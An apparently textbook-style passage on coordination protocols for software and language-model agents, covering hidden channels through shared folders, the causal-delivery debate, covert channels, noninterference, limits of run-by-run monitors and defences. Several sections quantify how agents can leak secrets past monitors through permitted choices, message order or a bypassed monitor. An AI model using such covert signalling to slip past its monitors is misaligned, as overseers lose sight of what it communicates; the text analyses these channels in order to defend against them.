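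He gives two remedies. The caller can read out the number of the first request, so that the friend can ask for a higher one. Alternatively, the computers can use physical clocks that agree closely enough. Let μ be the shortest time in which an event on one computer can influence an event on another, by any path. Let ε be the largest difference between two clocks, and κ the largest relative error in their speed. During a time μ, each clock advances by at least (1 − κ)μ, so the later event always gets the later time if

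ε ≤ (1 − κ)μ.

For ordinary quartz clocks κ is about one in a million, so the clocks need to agree to within roughly μ. Clocks that differ by up to 0.2 seconds are good enough for a telephone call, which takes several seconds, but not for a file that another agent can read 50 milliseconds after it changes.

### A test result in a shared folder

Suppose a coder tells a releaser whenever a new version of a program is ready, and a tester sends the releaser a verdict on each version. The coder and the tester also share a folder. The following run ends with the release of an untested version:

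1. The coder saves version 7 in the folder and sends the releaser Ready, which arrives.
2. The tester tests version 7, writes "passed" in a results file and sends the releaser Passed. This message is slow.
3. The coder reads the result in the file, saves version 8 and sends the releaser another Ready, which arrives at once.
4. Passed arrives. The releaser takes it as the verdict on version 8 and releases that version.

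Every agent has followed its local protocol, so the monitors detect no violation. Causal delivery doesn't help either, because the coder learned the result from the file and no chain of messages connects Passed to the second Ready. If the tester had instead messaged the result to the coder after sending Passed to the releaser, causal delivery would have held back the second Ready until Passed arrived.

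A mailbox would prevent this run because it keeps messages in the order the agents sent them, whatever caused that order. It would not help if the tester saved the file and then spent a minute writing its message, because the coder could send Ready first.

### The dispute over causal delivery

Cases like this led to an argument about whether networks should provide causal delivery at all. *Understanding the Limitations of Causally and Totally Ordered Communication* (Cheriton and Skeen, 1993) describes a factory where two copies of a control program share a database. One copy handles a request to start processing a batch, and the other a request to stop. The database records the start before the stop, but the two copies' announcements can reach another computer in the opposite order.

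In another of their examples, the hidden channel is a fire. One process reports a fire, a second reports that the fire is out, and the first then reports a new fire. If "fire out" arrives last, the receiver wrongly concludes that nothing is burning. Delivering all messages to everyone in the same order does not solve this, because that order may be wrong.

Cheriton and Skeen recommend putting the information agents need in the messages themselves, for example as version numbers. If a Passed message includes version number 7, the releaser cannot mistake it for a verdict on version 8. They argue that such numbers make causal delivery unnecessary. They also argue that causal delivery delays messages needlessly, because the network has to treat everything an agent has received as a possible cause of whatever it sends next.

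Ken Birman had developed Isis, a system that offered causal delivery. His paper *A Response to Cheriton and Skeen's Criticism* calls their discussion of ordering "distorted and incomplete". According to a reading group at MIT CSAIL (2013), he argued that causal delivery should be judged together with the other guarantees Isis provided, and that application developers should not have to work out which orders they need. He also rejected Cheriton and Skeen's assumptions about cost, for which they had published no measurements. In a later history of the field, Birman reports that causal ordering added only a few bytes to each message, and that the New York Stock Exchange used Isis for more than a decade without a disruption to trading.

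This record answers the objection about overhead well, but it doesn't affect the argument about hidden channels, since even a fast and reliable network doesn't track what passes through a shared database. Version numbers protect only the data that the designer thought to number, while causal delivery covers every dependency that runs through messages, including ones the designer overlooked. Agents that share a folder need version numbers in any case, and causal delivery can be a useful addition.

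### When shared state hides a broken protocol

A hidden channel can also make a faulty protocol appear to work. The following protocol failed the exact test because the reviewer cannot know which checklist to send:

planner → coder : {Feature. reviewer → coder : LongChecklist.end, Fix. reviewer → coder : ShortChecklist.end}

Suppose the planner also writes its choice on a task board that every agent can read. The reviewer looks at the board, always sends the right checklist, and passes every test. If someone later moves the reviewer to a machine without access to the board, it has to guess which checklist to send, even though nobody has changed the protocol or any agent's program.

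The reviewer can learn from the task board which branch it is on, so the proof that no local machines can implement this protocol no longer applies. Definitions of implementability exclude extra communication because the verdict would otherwise depend on the task board rather than on the protocol.

Designers can use this to detect hidden channels. If the exact test rejects a protocol but the agents keep succeeding, they are probably getting information from somewhere else. The tests should use both branches equally often, because a reviewer that guesses will then pass 20 in a row with a probability of only 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. If the planner instead picks Feature 95% of the time, a reviewer that always sends the long checklist will pass all 20 with a probability of 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, so success is much weaker evidence of a hidden channel.

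With language models, the extra information may come from the task description. If the planner and the reviewer both receive it, the reviewer may be able to predict the planner's choice without receiving a message, especially if both run on the same model. But the group will fail in the same way once the two agents' descriptions differ.

A more direct test is to give each agent a private copy of everything the group shares, stop the copies from updating, and run both branches again. If the group fails, it was relying on shared state. Success doesn't rule this out, because the designer may have forgotten to separate a resource.

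### Confinement and noninterference

The agents discussed so far were not trying to hide anything. Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers a customer who wants to run someone else's program on confidential data without letting the program pass the data on. Blocking the program's messages and files is not enough. It could encode the data in the bill for its services, which its owner sees. It could also vary how heavily it uses the machine, and another program on the same machine could measure the changes. Lampson reserved the term "covert channel" for paths not intended for communication, such as the machine's load. Later usage extends the term to any means of passing on information against the rules, including permitted messages.

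Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference (1982) defines what successful confinement would mean. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing that the first group does affects what the second group observes. For a system without randomness, let w be a sequence of inputs and let purge(w) be the same sequence without the first group's inputs. If obs(w) stands for what the second group observes, noninterference requires that, for every w,

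obs(w) = obs(purge(w)).

The same idea applies to a secret that one agent holds. Suppose a coder knows whether a customer is about to be sold, and a reviewer must not find out. Anything the reviewer observes must then be equally likely in either case.

A monitor that judges one run at a time cannot enforce this. Say the protocol lets the coder send the reviewer either a Brief or a Full report, and compare two coders:

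| Secret | Coder that tosses a coin | Coder that leaks the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Brief or Full | Brief |
| No | Brief or Full | Full |

Every run of the leaking coder is also a possible run of the innocent one, so a monitor that judges each run separately cannot block the leak without also blocking innocent behaviour. Only a comparison of runs with different secrets reveals the difference.

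Fred Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor that can only watch a run and stop it can enforce only safety properties. Whether a run satisfies a safety property depends on that run alone, and any violation is definite after finitely many steps. Monitors that drop or change messages can enforce more, but they too check one run at a time. In *Hyperproperties* (2010), Clarkson and Schneider gave a name to requirements that cannot be checked this way, such as noninterference. An ordinary property is a set of permitted runs, while a hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, each of which is a set of runs.

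In a system without randomness, two runs are enough to prove a leak if they differ only in the secret and the reviewer observes a difference. A language model's output can vary even when its input does not, so a tester would need many runs with each value of the secret to estimate whether it changes how often each report appears.

A monitor can still prevent the leak by enforcing a stricter rule, such as allowing only Full reports. The report type then carries no information, but the innocent coder can no longer send a Brief report when that would be more useful. If the coder does not need the secret for its work, it is better never to give the coder the secret.

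### How much permitted choices can carry

The information an agent can pass on through permitted choices grows quickly. One free choice among four branches can carry log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so 50 such choices can carry up to 100 bits, enough for a 12-character password at 8 bits per character. Every message is still legal. Reaching this limit requires a receiver that observes all the choices and knows the code, and a sender that doesn't need any of the choices for its actual work. Any free text in the messages can carry far more than the choices.

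A designer could also have a monitor compare how often an agent takes each branch with how often it usually does. If an agent usually takes one branch 85% of the time and each of the other three 5% of the time, it can pass on at most 0.85 bits per choice, or about 42 bits in total, while keeping to those frequencies. The check therefore cuts the limit by more than half but does not remove the channel.

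Reordering by the network can reduce the limit further. If all 50 messages are in transit together and arrive in a completely random order, the receiver learns only how often each branch occurred:

| Choices | Bits if the order survives | Bits if the order is random |
|---|---|---|
| 50 among four branches | 100 | 14.5 |
| 50 among two branches | 50 | 5.7 |

Messages often cannot arrive out of order, because each choice has to wait for a reply to the previous one and only one message is in transit at a time. When several messages are in transit, the receiver can use sequence numbers to put them back in order.

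The order in which an agent sends messages can itself carry information. If the protocol lets an agent send eight different messages in any order, it has 8! = 40,320 orders to choose from, which amounts to about 15 bits. With only two messages, the order carries one bit if the network preserves it. If the network swaps the two with probability q, the average falls to

1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

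bits per pair. This is about 0.53 when q is 0.1, and zero when q is 0.5.

An unordered network is therefore not a defence by itself. The bag model permits any delivery order, so a real network that fits the model may still deliver nearly all messages in the order the agents sent them. A designer cannot rely on such a network either to preserve order or to destroy it.

A monitor can destroy information carried by the order of messages by collecting messages for a while and releasing them in random order. This is safe only if the protocol doesn't depend on message order, as is the case for protocols in BSPL. It would break a protocol in which a reviewer has to read a planner's messages in sequence. Collecting messages also makes every agent wait for the next release.

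### Testing whether two agents could communicate

Before estimating how much information could pass between two agents, a designer can ask whether any could pass at all. Jaskolka and Khedri (2014), in *A Formulation of the Potential for Communication Condition using C2KA*, answer this with algebra. C2KA stands for Communicating Concurrent Kleene Algebra. It describes what agents do with expressions that combine simple behaviours by choice, sequence, repetition and parallel execution. It also describes stimuli, such as signals or messages, which reach every agent but need not affect all of them. If a stimulus s reaches an agent whose behaviour is a, two operations give the result:

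- s ∘ a is how the agent behaves afterwards.
- λ(s, a) is the stimulus that the agent sends out in response.

Agent A, with behaviour a, can influence agent B, with behaviour b, directly in two ways:

- **Through a stimulus:** some s makes A send out a stimulus that includes t, and t changes how B behaves. In symbols, t ≤ λ(s, a) and t ∘ b ≠ b.
- **Through the shared environment:** b depends on a, for example because B reads a variable that A sets.

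A has the potential to communicate with B if a chain of such links, which may mix both kinds, leads from A to B. Suppose a company wants to keep a coder from influencing an auditor, and the two exchange no messages. The coder saves files in a folder, a tester reads them, and the tester sends the auditor a report. The first link runs through the environment and the second is a stimulus, so the coder has the potential to communicate with the auditor. A check that covered only messages, or only shared resources, would miss this path.

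Jaskolka and Khedri prefer this to relying on capacity, the long-run rate at which a channel can carry information. They cite Moskowitz and Kang's example of a channel that has zero capacity but can still carry any message.

The analyst must list the dependencies between agents, and the test misses any shared resource left off the list. It also shows only that agents can communicate, not that they do. In a group where all agents exchange messages, almost every pair has a path between them, so the test is most useful for pairs that should have no contact.

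Jaskolka and Khedri also examine the effect of replacing an agent in the middle of a path from A to B. Making that agent repeat its behaviour leaves the path intact. Replacing it with an agent that does nothing breaks the path, provided that no stimulus can make it active again. They conclude that A can then no longer communicate with B, but this is true only if no other path connects them, a condition missing from their printed result. They also warn that disabling an agent may make the whole system useless.

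### Defences and their costs

A designer can close or narrow many of these channels, but each defence leaves something open and makes the group slower or less flexible.

| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send all traffic through monitors | Messages outside the protocol | Permitted choices and timing | Extra delay, and a failed monitor can halt the group |
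| Separate shared resources | Signals through files, caches and machine load | Everything the agents send each other | Duplicate resources, and agents cannot use each other's work directly |
| Add random delays | Signals that need precise timing | Slower signals | Longer waits for everyone |
| Remove needless choices | Signals in those choices | Choices that the task requires | Less room for agents to adapt |
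| Make a shared store a role | Unrecorded reads and writes | The contents of what agents store | A message for every access |

Monitors stop messages outside the protocol only if the agents have no other way to reach each other. A coder can bypass its monitor if it can open its own network connections or run a program that can.

It is hard to be sure that agents are separate, because a single forgotten resource can connect them. *Privacy protocols* (Castiglione, Pavlovic and Seidel, 2019) describes the same difficulty by contrasting secrecy with privacy. Secrecy usually concerns one channel, which encryption can protect, but privacy requires that the whole network have no covert channels.

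Designers lose little by removing choices that serve no purpose. If a coder can submit the same report in any of four formats, requiring one format eliminates up to two bits of covert communication per report. A reviewer's choice between approving and rejecting has to stay, so each review can still carry one bit.

When agents need to share information, the designer can turn the shared store into a role with its own local protocol. For one round of the release example, this gives:

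tester → store : Passed, store → releaser : Passed, store → coder : Passed, coder → releaser : Ready

The coder now receives the result in a message, and the releaser must read Passed before the next Ready. This works under peer-to-peer FIFO, where an early Ready can wait in its own queue. It also works with mailboxes, because Passed enters the releaser's mailbox before the coder can send Ready. The exact test can check this because the formerly hidden channel is now part of the protocol. In the checklist example, the task board would send the reviewer the planner's choice, in effect a control message.

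This remedy requires agents to reach the store only by message. Cheriton and Skeen considered that impractical for parts of one program that share memory, because sending a message takes much longer than reading memory. The delay matters less to agents that spend several seconds on each model call. But a coder whose build reads thousands of files could not send a message for each one, and would have to fetch a complete, numbered copy of the folder before starting. The store can also crash, so the protocol needs crash branches for it.
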